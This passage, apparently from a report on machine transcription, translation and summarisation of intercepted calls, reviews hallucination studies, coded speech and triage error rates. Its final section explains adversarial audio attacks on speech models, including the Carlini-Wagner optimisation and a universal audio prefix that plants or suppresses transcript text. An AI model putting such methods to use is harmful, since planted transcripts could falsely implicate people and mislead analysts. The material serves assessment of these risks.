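The best-known study of the problem, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now dated. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of English interviews through OpenAI's Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and causes long pauses. The researchers compared two runs of the recordings, checked the differences by hand, and found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the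 method missed any invention that came out the same both times. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Inventions were also more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful because they contained, for example, violence or made-up names. One speaker said that three guys took care of them. Whisper added that two people were called Mike and Coleman, and that the speaker's uncle led "the related units". In an intelligence chain, entity extraction could record two named men and a commander from that passage, and nothing in the transcript would distinguish them from people the speaker had mentioned.

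By December 2023, Whisper still invented content for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the recordings through services from five other companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was too strong, because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

Later tests did find the problem elsewhere. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, chosen because the seven models disagreed strongly on them. Human annotators marked every word that had no counterpart in the audio. The models invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. Because the clips were deliberately hard, these rates don't show how often the models invent text on ordinary calls.

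Thirteen invented words and phrases, including "you", "okay" and "thank you", were on all seven models' lists. Two speech recognizers can therefore agree on something that nobody said, which makes a second model less useful to an agency as a check.

Recent models rarely invent text when transcribing ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested eight and found invented text in about 0.01% of English samples, 0.1% to 0.4% of dialect samples and 0.3% to 1.8% of samples that mixed languages. Qwen3-ASR, a Chinese model, invented text in 0.018% of Mandarin samples. But in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a version of the same model produced text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise. The two tests differ in more than the audio, but the second rate is over a thousand times higher, which is too large a gap for differences in method to explain. A vendor's score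 on clean speech is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle recordings without speech, such as those from a phone left off the hook.

Models also invent more when speech is unfamiliar, much as they do when it is noisy. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. The further a set of recordings departed from standard audiobook readings, the more the models invented, with a correlation of 0.91. In a medical conversation, "probably I had asthma" became "What about Erasmus?" Intercepted calls differ greatly from audiobooks, so models probably invent more when transcribing them too.

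Developers can train a model to stay silent, but a careless attempt teaches it to ignore real speech too. Zolkepli, who works for a Malaysian company, compared several versions of Whisper on 42 clips of room noise and on short phrases that somebody, or a computer voice, really had spoken:

| Version | Noise clips with invented words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
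| Malaysian version trained with extra non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

Zolkepli trained the last version on noise paired with empty transcripts and on recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you", so that it learned when they were really spoken. This version still wrote words for 47.8% of a larger set of real recordings without a voice.

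The tests ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's own software, and Zolkepli argues that many commercial installations also lack them. In a 2025 test cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), large-v3 had a hallucination rate of 40.3% on other non-speech audio. Retraining can also reduce hallucinations with little loss of accuracy. In *AURA* (2026), it cut the same model's rate on a collection of city noises from 89% to about 4%, while its word error rate on clean audiobook readings rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

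Retraining may work partly because the model already has the information it needs. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) showed that a simple classifier can tell speech from non-speech using Whisper's internal activity, even when Whisper produces confident text for both. An agency that runs its own copy of the model could use such a classifier to flag suspect passages.

General-purpose models that accept audio vary widely in whether they invent speech. *HalluAudio* (2026) describes one noise clip from which GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, produced a sentence about rising tuition costs. In *MECAT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported that two silent clips contained no speech, while several smaller models made up remarks such as "I'm gonna be a daddy".

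Models can also invent content when a recording is clear but an analyst asks about something that nobody mentioned. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) tested this with 376 questions about passages that 40 people had read aloud. A cascade invented answers 67.7% of the time and a direct model 69.8%. On a matched set of 214 questions, the cascade invented answers for 11.1% when a computer voice read the passages and 65.9% when people did. Many tests of speech software use computer voices because they are cheap, and these tests may make cascades look much safer than they are.

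### Translations detached from their source

A translation can be fluent English and still have little or nothing to do with the original. This is rare for widely used languages. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that huge amounts of text had to be translated to collect enough examples for training. That training cut the rate of such translations by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages that it had not included. But all the translations were out of English, and agencies mostly translate into English.

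The problem is much worse for languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Invented content was common with every model, and in many cases the models invented the entire English version of a set of medical conversations. Some output was random, some was on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and some was a proper translation with extra content added.

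Invented text on the right topic is the most dangerous for an analyst, because it matches what they expect to read. Many inventions had religious themes, probably because scripture makes up much of the text available in small languages. Others were violent or aggressive, and a triage system would put those at the top of an analyst's list.

Developers often train a small translation model on a larger one's output, which can also spread the larger model's errors. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that when the larger model was poor at translating English into Bambara, the main language of Mali, training the small model on more of those translations made it invent more content.

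The link between scarce data and invention may not hold for every task. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes work on over a hundred language pairs in which translation models invented content mostly in low-resource languages. It also describes a study of 30 languages and six families of language models that found no notable correlation between scarce data and invention. The Dinka and Kanuri translation results are hard to explain without scarce data, but an agency can't assume that a language is safe just because it has plenty of text.

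*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the models it tested kept negation almost perfectly in most of the languages, so the old worry about a dropped "not" applies less to current models. Negative sentences in Chinese seemed to be an exception, but a manual check of translations into English found that 89.8% of the apparent failures had kept the negation in another form, such as "unclear" for "not clear", which the counting software had missed.

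Models still sometimes reverse the meaning of difficult text. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 translate Buddhist scriptures from Pali. Among the translations that diverged most from the others, 14% had a major error, though a random sample would have contained fewer errors. Omissions were the most common, but some translations added content, reversed a negation or attributed an action to the wrong person.

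### What summaries add

A summary can contradict its source or add to it. If the speakers on a call say the delivery is on Thursday, "Nasser to deliver pipes on Tuesday" contradicts them, and a careful reader can find the error by checking the day in the transcript. "Nasser to deliver pipes on Thursday for a cousin's repair firm" adds a detail, and the reader has to read the whole transcript to confirm that nobody mentioned such a firm.

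Additions can also be true. In the summary of the original call, "plumbing dealer" was correct, but it came from a database rather than the call. Researchers therefore distinguish *faithfulness* (agreement with the source) from *factuality* (agreement with the world). An intelligence summary needs both. If a model adds a true detail from its training data, the analyst may think the speaker knew it.

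Whether people or models write better summaries can depend on which of the two standards is used. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

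Earlier studies found fewer inventions in model summaries than in human ones. Liu and colleagues argue that those studies counted every addition as an invention, including background that human writers add on purpose. When they checked claims against outside sources instead, the human summaries contained fewer inventions. This correction is fair for news and science writing, but an agency may prefer the stricter rule of counting every addition, because it needs to know what came from the call.

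Some summaries mislead without inventing facts, by making a claim sound more certain than it was. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), models answering questions about documents turned a senator's opinion about TikTok into a statement of fact about its dangers. They rarely made up facts or numbers, but they often left out who had made the claim. In a summary of an intercept, the same omission could turn "a neighbor thinks Nasser is bringing weapons" into "Nasser is bringing weapons", which calls for a very different response.

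Translation adds another chance for models to invent content. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models summarize 200 English news articles in 24 languages. One article was about a man who denied allegations of manipulating a Wikipedia profile. A Korean summary presented the allegation as fact, reporting that he had been sanctioned for the manipulation. In another example, the German summary correctly described a match as a Scottish Cup semifinal, but the Hungarian summary called it the final and the Turkish summary called it a "Champions Cup" semifinal. A reader who knew only Hungarian would have had no reason to doubt that summary.

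In *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025), human annotators marked four kinds of factual error in cross-language summaries, and invented events were the most frequent. Extra training to follow instructions sometimes made inventions more common. The human-written reference summaries also contained inventions, so a model trained on them learns from bad examples.

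### A faithful summary of a wrong translation

Suppose the Arabic speaker in another invented call mentions a cousin's opinion. The original is given here in English:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | My cousin thinks Nasser will not bring the pipes on Thursday. |
| Translation | My cousin thinks Nasser will bring the pipes on Thursday. |
| Summary | Nasser to bring pipes on Thursday. |

Software that compares the summary with the translation can find one error, the presentation of the cousin's opinion as fact. Someone then corrects the summary to "Caller's cousin thinks Nasser will bring pipes on Thursday." This version passes the check but is still the opposite of what the cousin thinks. An accurate summary would fail because "will not bring" contradicts the translation.

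Better checking software would not solve this, because its only inputs are the translation and the summary. If the cousin had really thought that Nasser would bring the pipes, both inputs would be the same, and so would the result. The software can catch the mistake only if something else in the translation reveals it, for example if the other speaker answers, "Then who will?"

Checking summaries only against the translation can make a bad chain look very good. Suppose that in 1,000 calls, the translator makes serious errors in 40 that reach the summaries, and the summarizer makes errors in 20 others. A perfect check against the translation finds only the summarizer's errors. After somebody fixes those, the measured error rate is zero, but 4% of the summaries are still wrong.

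Published scores need the same caution. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) tested summaries of text from screenshots in ten languages. For any one model, the average faithfulness score varied by at most 0.12 points between languages, and scores for avoiding invented content were all between 9.95 and 10. The automatic judge gave these excellent scores by comparing each summary with a translated text in the same language. Professionals had translated those texts and people had reviewed them, so the translations probably contained few errors. If a machine translation from a poorly supported language invented a conversation, the same method could give an equally high score to a summary of it.

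The study also found that severe compression did far more damage than a change of language. Reducing a ten-minute call to a one-line alert is an example of severe compression.

Checking a summary against the Arabic transcript would reveal the missing "not", but not a surname that the speech recognizer had transcribed incorrectly, because the transcript would contain the same wrong name. To check every stage, an analyst has to compare the summary with the recording.

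### Summarize first or translate first?

An agency can translate the whole call and summarize the English, or summarize the call in its original language and translate the summary. Translating first gives analysts a full English text to search and lets the summarizer work in the language it probably handles best. Summarizing first leaves only a sentence or two to translate, so a linguist can check the translation in a minute. Software can also compare the summary with the transcript before translation can change the meaning. But the translator has less context for interpreting ambiguous words.

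Ryu and colleagues compared both orders with a single step in which the model wrote the foreign-language summary directly. These are the scores for factual consistency, from 1 to 5, in the languages with the least training data:

| Model | Summarize first | Translate first | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.55 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 3.20 | 2.02 | 3.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.50 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
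| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.02 | 4.01 | 4.08 |

Translating first badly hurt Tiny Aya's summaries and made almost no difference to those of Qwen3.5 9B, the best of the four models. All four are small, and a language model scored the summaries. The articles were in English, so translating first meant writing a long text in a language such as Burmese or Khmer and then summarizing it in that language. An agency translating into English has an easier task.

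*VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026) tested summarization from English and into English, using spoken news in 24 languages. It compared the output with professional summaries on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Translating before summarizing lowered the average score by 0.081 when the speech was in English and by 0.012 when the summary was in English. Nearly all of both losses came from Qwen3-Omni when it had no examples to follow. It sometimes translated a long article and then left out the summary, or invented material toward the end of the translation. The order hardly mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

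Jeon and colleagues used edited news read by a computer voice, and their similarity score could easily miss an invented name. Still, there is no sign that a strong model working into English loses much in either order. Ease of checking is therefore a better basis for the choice, and it favors summarizing first, at least for calls that might end up in a report.

### How automatic checks work

A faithfulness checker usually splits a summary into separate claims and checks each one against the source. Some checkers are small models trained on pairs of texts and claims that people have labeled supported or unsupported. Others are general language models given a list of questions to answer. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty alone, such as whether the summary leaves out words like "may" or "appears to", and whether it still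 attributes claims to the right people. Those questions suit intelligence summaries well. A general question about accuracy can miss these errors, since the rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent even if it omits every specific detail.

Checkers make many mistakes even in English. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that MiniCheck, a small checker, reached a *balanced accuracy* of 69.9% on one set of news summaries and 74.3% on another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would give 50%. About 90% of the summaries in the first set were faithful. If MiniCheck were right 70% of the time on both kinds, out of 1,000 summaries it would catch 70 of the 100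 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 faithful ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct, and 30 unfaithful summaries would pass.

The human labels behind these figures are unreliable too. One false sentence is supposed to make a whole summary unfaithful, but *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that annotators on four widely used tests seemed to judge summaries by their average sentence. A manual review confirmed that many summaries labeled "faithful" contained errors. A checker trained on such labels, or selected using them, may let through a summary with four true sentences and a fifth that contains an invented name.

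Checking for invented content is harder in languages other than English. Most checkers and test sets are in English, and Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, found that models are better at checking summaries in the languages they handle better in general. Checking is therefore weakest in languages such as Dinka, where translations most need checking. Using the same model to translate and to check adds to the risk, because it may misread the original the same way both times.

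Strong models can also disagree about whether a summary contains invented content, so an agency that checks summaries with only one model may miss it. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same 1,000 summaries of Bengali text, all written by a small model. GPT-5.2 found invented content in none of them, and Claude found it in 25.5%. Five people then reviewed 200 of the summaries, and their ratings showed that GPT-5.2 was too generous, giving high marks to summaries with minor factual errors.

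## What happens to coded, euphemistic and mixed-language speech?

A chain can transcribe, translate and summarize a call without error and still give it the wrong priority. Triage software can miss a call that matters or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

False alarms pile up because real threats are rare. Suppose that 10 calls in 1,000,000 concern a planned attack, and that the software detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

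True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The software classifies 99.9% of calls correctly, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 168 hours. If the agency raises the threshold until only 0.01% of innocent calls set off an alert, detection might fall to 60%. Analysts would then have far less work, with 6 true alerts among about 100 false ones, but they would miss four of the ten target calls instead of one. An overworked office will probably be tempted to set the threshold too high, because staff see false alarms every day but don't notice a missed call until something happens.

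All of this assumes that the words in a call give the software something to detect.

### A wedding in Manchester

In early April 2009 Abid Naseer, a Pakistani student in Manchester, emailed a man he called Sohaib about his *nikah*, an Islamic wedding, to a woman named Nadia, planned for after the 15th and before the 20th of that month. American prosecutors later argued that Sohaib worked for al-Qaeda, that the wedding meant a car bombing at a shopping center, and that Nadia meant ammonium nitrate. Other women's names in the emails also stood for ingredients, according to Just Security's *A Terrorist Conspiracy Via Email*. "Huma", described as weak and hard to convince, stood for hydrogen peroxide, which is difficult to concentrate, and "Fozia" stood for flour.

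The emails quoted at the trial appear to have been in English, so there was nothing to transcribe or translate. A faithful summary would have been "Naseer to marry Nadia, mid-April". Entity extraction would have created a record for a woman who did not exist, and automated triage would probably not have flagged the email. A code like this one has to fool people as well as models, unlike altered audio, which is meant to fool a model without human listeners noticing the change.

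Even people with access to secret evidence disagreed about the emails. British police arrested Naseer and eleven others on 8 April, found no explosives, and released them without charge. The government then tried to deport some of them. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission's *Open Judgment* (2009) records the Security Service's view that the wedding in the emails "most likely" stood for an attack and that the women could stand for ingredients. Naseer's lawyer called this far-fetched. The commission had to decide only whether the Security Service was clearly wrong, and found that it was not.

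By May 2010 the commission was sure that the women stood for explosives. It found Naseer's explanation utterly implausible, but it gave its reasons for this reading, and for identifying the correspondent as an al-Qaeda operative, in a secret judgment, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Abdul Wahab Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). It also concluded that one of the five men whose cases it heard had probably not known of the plan. A New York jury convicted Naseer in 2015, and he received a 40-year sentence.

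The jury also heard evidence from outside the emails. British agents who had watched Naseer for weeks never saw him with a woman, and his real former fiancée testified that he had called off their wedding in late March. Najibullah Zazi, who had planned to bomb the New York subway, testified that the same handler had told him to use the word "marriage" to mean an attack. In September 2009, just before driving to New York, Zazi wrote to the handler that "the marriage is ready," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Al-Qaeda Operative Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*.

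A statement in the records of the Senate Judiciary Committee confirms that the NSA intercepted Zazi's coded emails on 6 and 7 September. Investigators found him because they were already monitoring the handler's account, not because software had flagged the mention of a wedding. Software that treated every such mention as a sign of a possible attack would be useless on ordinary traffic. If 1% of the million calls mentioned a wedding, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

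Watching known accounts raises the base rate, which here is the share of messages that concern attacks. Suppose an agency collects 1,000 messages to and from accounts it has linked to plotters, and 10 of them concern attacks. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the software from the first example would now raise 9 true alerts and about 1 false one.

Sometimes a person can supply the code. In March 2026, a New York jury convicted Asif Merchant of plotting political assassinations for Iran. He had told an acquaintance, who was an informant, that he would send word from overseas in code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian Intelligence Agent Convicted of Terrorism and Murder for Hire*.

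### Slang that word lists miss

Slang is easier to detect than a private code because many people use it and the rest of the sentence often reveals it. The traditional method, a list of suspicious words, fails when the listed words also have ordinary meanings or when speakers adopt new words.

Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, compared word lists with language models. They took all 5,895 tweets containing "smack" from a 1% sample of Twitter for September 2022. "Smack" can mean heroin but usually means hitting something, and only 28 of the tweets were about opioids. One researcher labeled every tweet by hand and was unsure about 102. The F1 score in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged tweets that were about opioids with the share of opioid tweets found.

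| Method | Flagged | About opioids | Labeler unsure | Not about opioids | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every "smack" | 5,895 | 28 | 102 | 5,765 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 0.540 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 25 | 7 | 1 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.862 |

All three models did far better than relying on the word alone. Gemini missed the fewest opioid tweets but raised the most false alarms, so the best model depends on whether missed tweets or false alarms do more harm.

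GPT-5's result is almost the same as that of the invented system at the start of this section. It found 89% of the opioid tweets and, if the unclear ones count as false alarms, wrongly flagged 0.09% of the rest. Five in six of its flags were right because opioid tweets were relatively common, at one in every 211 "smack" tweets. If one call in 100,000 were a threat, only about one alert in a hundred would be right at the same two rates.

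Even with the unclear tweets left out, 5,765 innocent tweets are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 0.05%, which would mean about 500 false alarms in a million calls.

To imitate new slang, Carpenter and colleagues replaced the drug words in 80 opioid tweets with the names of Pokémon characters, and did the same to the ambiguous words in 80 innocent tweets. The four models they tested (these three and GPT-4) found an average of 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration found 10%. The 98% would be lower on real traffic, where far fewer than half the messages are about drugs, but the models' errors on unfamiliar words were mostly missed opioid tweets. The models could also use the rest of each tweet as context, which a careful conspirator would disguise, for example by making the whole message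 about a wedding.

GPT-4's content filter also blocked 267 of the "smack" tweets. None of them was about opioids, and Carpenter and colleagues found that the filter mostly blocked tweets for graphic violence or sex. Counting blocked tweets as "not relevant" did no harm in a study of drug slang, but an intelligence agency that did the same could discard a threat because it was violent.

Recognizing that a word is code is also easier than working out what it stands for. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) reports that an older model, Qwen-VL, misread "7" in a drug message as morphine.

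Translation can remove all the clues that a phrase is coded. Chinese reviewers sometimes write a phrase that literally reads "newspaper eat" to mean that food is not tasty. A literal English translation would at least puzzle an analyst, but one smoothed into a sentence about reading over lunch would not. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on the original Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model was the most precise but missed more.

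### Two languages in one sentence

*Code-switching* means changing language within a conversation or a sentence, usually with no intent to hide anything. A Saudi manager may say in Arabic that the team has to "ship" the "update" by tomorrow's "deadline", using English for the quoted words. Many speech systems first identify a single language and then transcribe everything as that language, so they treat part of this sentence as the wrong language.

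*Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial speech recognition services on sentences that mixed English with Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian or German. ElevenLabs had an average word error rate of 13.2%, compared with 38.6% for OpenAI, 39.4% for Google and 43.6% for Microsoft's Azure. Azure identifies the language of each segment of speech separately and cannot switch languages within a sentence. This restriction can't fully explain Azure's errors, because OpenAI's model doesn't have it and did only slightly better.

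Google's error rate was 4.1% for German mixed with English but 59.7% for Egyptian Arabic mixed with English. Some of that gap comes from spelling, because writing the English word "feature" in Arabic letters counts as an error. One Persian example had a word error rate of 30.8% even though the only differences from the reference transcript were spelling choices of this kind. An analyst searching for "feature" would still miss a transcript that has the word in Arabic letters.

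The researchers work for a company that sells data, chose hard sentences on purpose, and had speakers perform them in quiet rooms. They did not test the same speakers without the English words, so the results can't show how much the switching itself raises the error rate. Other tests give only a rough idea. Farooq and Saz (2025), in *SAGE*, report an error rate of about 39.5% for an older version of Whisper on Arabic-English speech. They cut this to 31.1% with a much smaller model trained partly on mixed speech spliced together from recordings. The lowest rate in the earlier entity extraction test, on unmixed standard Arabic, was 15.1%, but those speakers were reading aloud.

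Whisper's transcripts often don't show where a speaker switched languages. *SLURP-TN* (2026), which presents a collection of Tunisian speech, found that Whisper tends to write mixed sentences entirely in Arabic script and sometimes turns dialect into standard Arabic. A translator that receives an English word in Arabic letters may take it for a name. If Whisper has replaced a dialect word with a standard one that means something else, the translator cannot recover the original.

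Automated systems can misidentify Arabic dialects even when speakers use no English. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in Arabic speech processing that included identifying which country's dialect a speaker used. The organizers' system was right 81% of the time on recordings like those it had trained on, but only 29% of the time on new kinds of recordings. The best competing system was right 56% of the time on the new kinds. An agency that used the best competing system to send each call to a model for the right dialect would choose the wrong model for 44% of such recordings.

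The same competition simulated a very poor connection by cutting dialect recordings to a quarter of their usual sampling rate. The best entry's word error rate was 43%, and the runner-up's was 50%. Better models alone may not be enough, because there is little dialect speech to train them on. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) lists a collection of mostly standard Arabic with 1,914 hours of transcribed audio, and one of Yemeni conversations with 4.8 hours.

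### "Good morning"

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture on Facebook of himself at a building site in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit, smiling next to a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette. His Arabic caption meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

In *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), the police confirmed that they had held the man on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's details, according to *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Inquirer, 2017).

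Dialect probably contributed to the mistranslation. Arabic speakers commenting on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) explained that the caption was a single colloquial word, short for a wish that God give people a good morning. It differs by one letter from a word for "slaughter". Another reader found a rare dictionary meaning, "to attack in the morning". None of the commenters could say which of these, if either, had caused the error. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, Facebook apologized for an error in its translation systems.

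A builder next to a bulldozer is an ordinary sight, so the picture should have helped the police question the translation. But they already believed the caption was a threat, and attackers had used bulldozers before, so they took the picture as further evidence.

### Would a language model do better?

A current language model would be much less likely to mistranslate that greeting, and if it were also given the picture, it could point out that the man was at work. Models can also recognize references that human readers miss. All four models in the opioid study gave a tweet that mentioned "actavis" a different label from the human one. The researchers reviewed the tweet and found that the models were probably right, because Actavis once made a cough syrup containing codeine.

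The opposing worry is that a model told to look for threats will find them where there are none, as the police did with the bulldozer. Gemini's 45 doubtful or wrong flags on "smack" are some evidence for this, though GPT-5 had only 5, which suggests that the problem varies a lot between models. Neither result comes from intercepted calls, and drug slang is a fairly easy test. A tweet about heroin usually contains other signs of heroin, whereas Naseer's emails, read one at a time, seemed to be about a young man's plans to marry. A model that flagged them on the text alone would also flag many emails about real engagements.

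Language models therefore handle slang clearly better than word lists do, and they are most useful on calls that an agency already has another reason to examine. General traffic gives them little evidence for detecting a private code.

A model's guess does more harm if it replaces the original words. If the invented Karim Nasser says "pipes" and a machine translator outputs "weapons" because he is under suspicion, every later stage will treat "weapons" as his own word. In the British case, the tribunal had the emails verbatim and the Security Service's view of what they "most likely" meant as a separate assessment, so Naseer's lawyer could argue that the wedding they mentioned was a real one.

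## Can crafted audio make a system write an attacker's sentence?

Researchers can alter a recording so that a speech recognition or speech translation model writes a sentence that nobody said. In laboratory tests, some of these attacks succeed more than nine times in ten when the researchers have a copy of the model. An intercepted phone call is a much harder target, because the attacker probably doesn't know which model will process it, and the phone network distorts the altered sound. None of the results below comes from an attack on an intelligence agency's software.

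### Searching for a quiet change

Suppose the caller in the invented example says that Karim Nasser will deliver the pipes on Thursday, and an attacker wants the transcript to read "Karim Nasser is in Cairo until Friday." The model writes the most probable sentence, and at first the probability of the Cairo sentence is almost zero. But a digital recording is a long list of numbers, thousands for each second, and a tiny change to any of them slightly shifts the probabilities. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes make the Cairo sentence more probable, apply them, and repeat until it is the most probable sentence.

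Without a limit, the search could simply drown out the caller, and anyone who listened would notice. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, wrote the problem like this:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

- x is the original recording.
- δ is the change, a list of numbers as long as the recording, so x + δ is the altered recording.
- t is the target sentence.
- ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t, so it falls as the target sentence becomes more probable.
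- ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, which measures their total energy.
- c sets how much the search cares about producing the sentence compared with keeping the change small.
- dB_x(δ) is the loudness of the change relative to the recording, in decibels, and τ is the most that the attacker allows.

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an early neural speech recognizer. They took 100 recordings, chose ten false sentences for each, and got the exact sentence every time. Their changes to the audio were on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They also made the model write sentences for classical music and write nothing for speech. Getting an empty transcript took an even quieter change than getting a false sentence, and it may be enough for someone who wants triage to ignore a call.

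That study is now mainly of historical interest, and its conditions strongly favored the attacker. Carlini and Wagner had full access to the model and fed it the altered files directly. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker removed the planted sentence, and so did adding random noise too faint to disturb an ordinary transcription. Carlini and Wagner could make an alteration survive added noise or MP3 compression only by making it louder.

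*Full access* means having the model's internal numbers, which anyone can get by downloading an open model such as Whisper. An attacker who sees only the outputs, such as a customer of a commercial service, can submit recordings and read the transcripts, but has to find the right changes to the audio by trial and error. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* that methods at the time needed hundreds of thousands of attempts and days of computing for a single recording.

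Someone whose phone an agency is tapping has even less to work with, because the agency doesn't show him its transcripts. He would have to prepare the audio on a model he can obtain and hope it also works on the agency's.

### An attack on speech translation

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked Meta's Seamless models and Nvidia's Canary, which translate speech directly. They had full access to the models. The main test paired each of twelve recordings in six languages with five short target phrases, such as "Shame on you" and "Are you insane?", for 60 attempts in all. An attempt succeeded if the translation was close enough in meaning to the target, so "You should be ashamed" would count for "Shame on you".

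They repeated the test with three limits on the strength of the added noise. The table shows the results for translation into English by the largest Seamless model. PESQ is a standard estimate of how people would rate the sound quality of speech, from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (excellent).

| Noise limit | Successes | PESQ with the attack | PESQ with random noise of the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
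| Highest | 59 of 60 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Middle | 52 of 60 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Lowest | 32 of 60 | 2.37 | 2.66 |

The study's own sound-quality scores are too low for the changes to be imperceptible, as it calls them. At the middle limit, sound quality was close to the bottom of the scale and no better than with random noise. Even at the lowest limit, where the attack failed almost half the time, it was mediocre. The altered recordings did preserve the speaker's voice better than random noise did, and ratings from 20 listeners suggest that most recordings at the middle limit were still easy to follow.

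Audible noise may not matter much to someone attacking an intelligence chain. Noisy phone calls are common, and if triage ranks the call low, nobody will play it.

The choice of phrases is a bigger limitation. A paraphrased insult is still an insult, but an attacker who wants to plant a name or date needs the exact one. None of the five phrases contained a name or date, so we can't tell from the 52 successes how often this attack could turn "Thursday" into "Friday".

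### One sound that works before any speech

An attacker who alters a finished recording knows every word in it, but during a live call he doesn't know what the other person will say. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026) solves this problem with a sound about a second long that comes before the speech and works whatever the speaker says next.

In many models each new word depends partly on the words already written, and the attack exploits this. If the crafted audio controls the first few words, it can make the model write the attacker's sentence and then transcribe the real speech. It can also make the model write the attacker's sentence followed by the marker that ends a transcript, so the model stops before transcribing the real speech.

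When the researchers fed the files in directly, the sound added a chosen phrase to the start of the transcript in 97.6% of attempts, averaged over 13 open models. Most of these models then transcribed the real speech almost normally, but in the two large versions of Whisper about a fifth of the remaining words changed. Replacing the whole transcript worked in 84% to almost 100% of attempts on the eight models tested. These are exact matches, so they are more impressive than the translation results.

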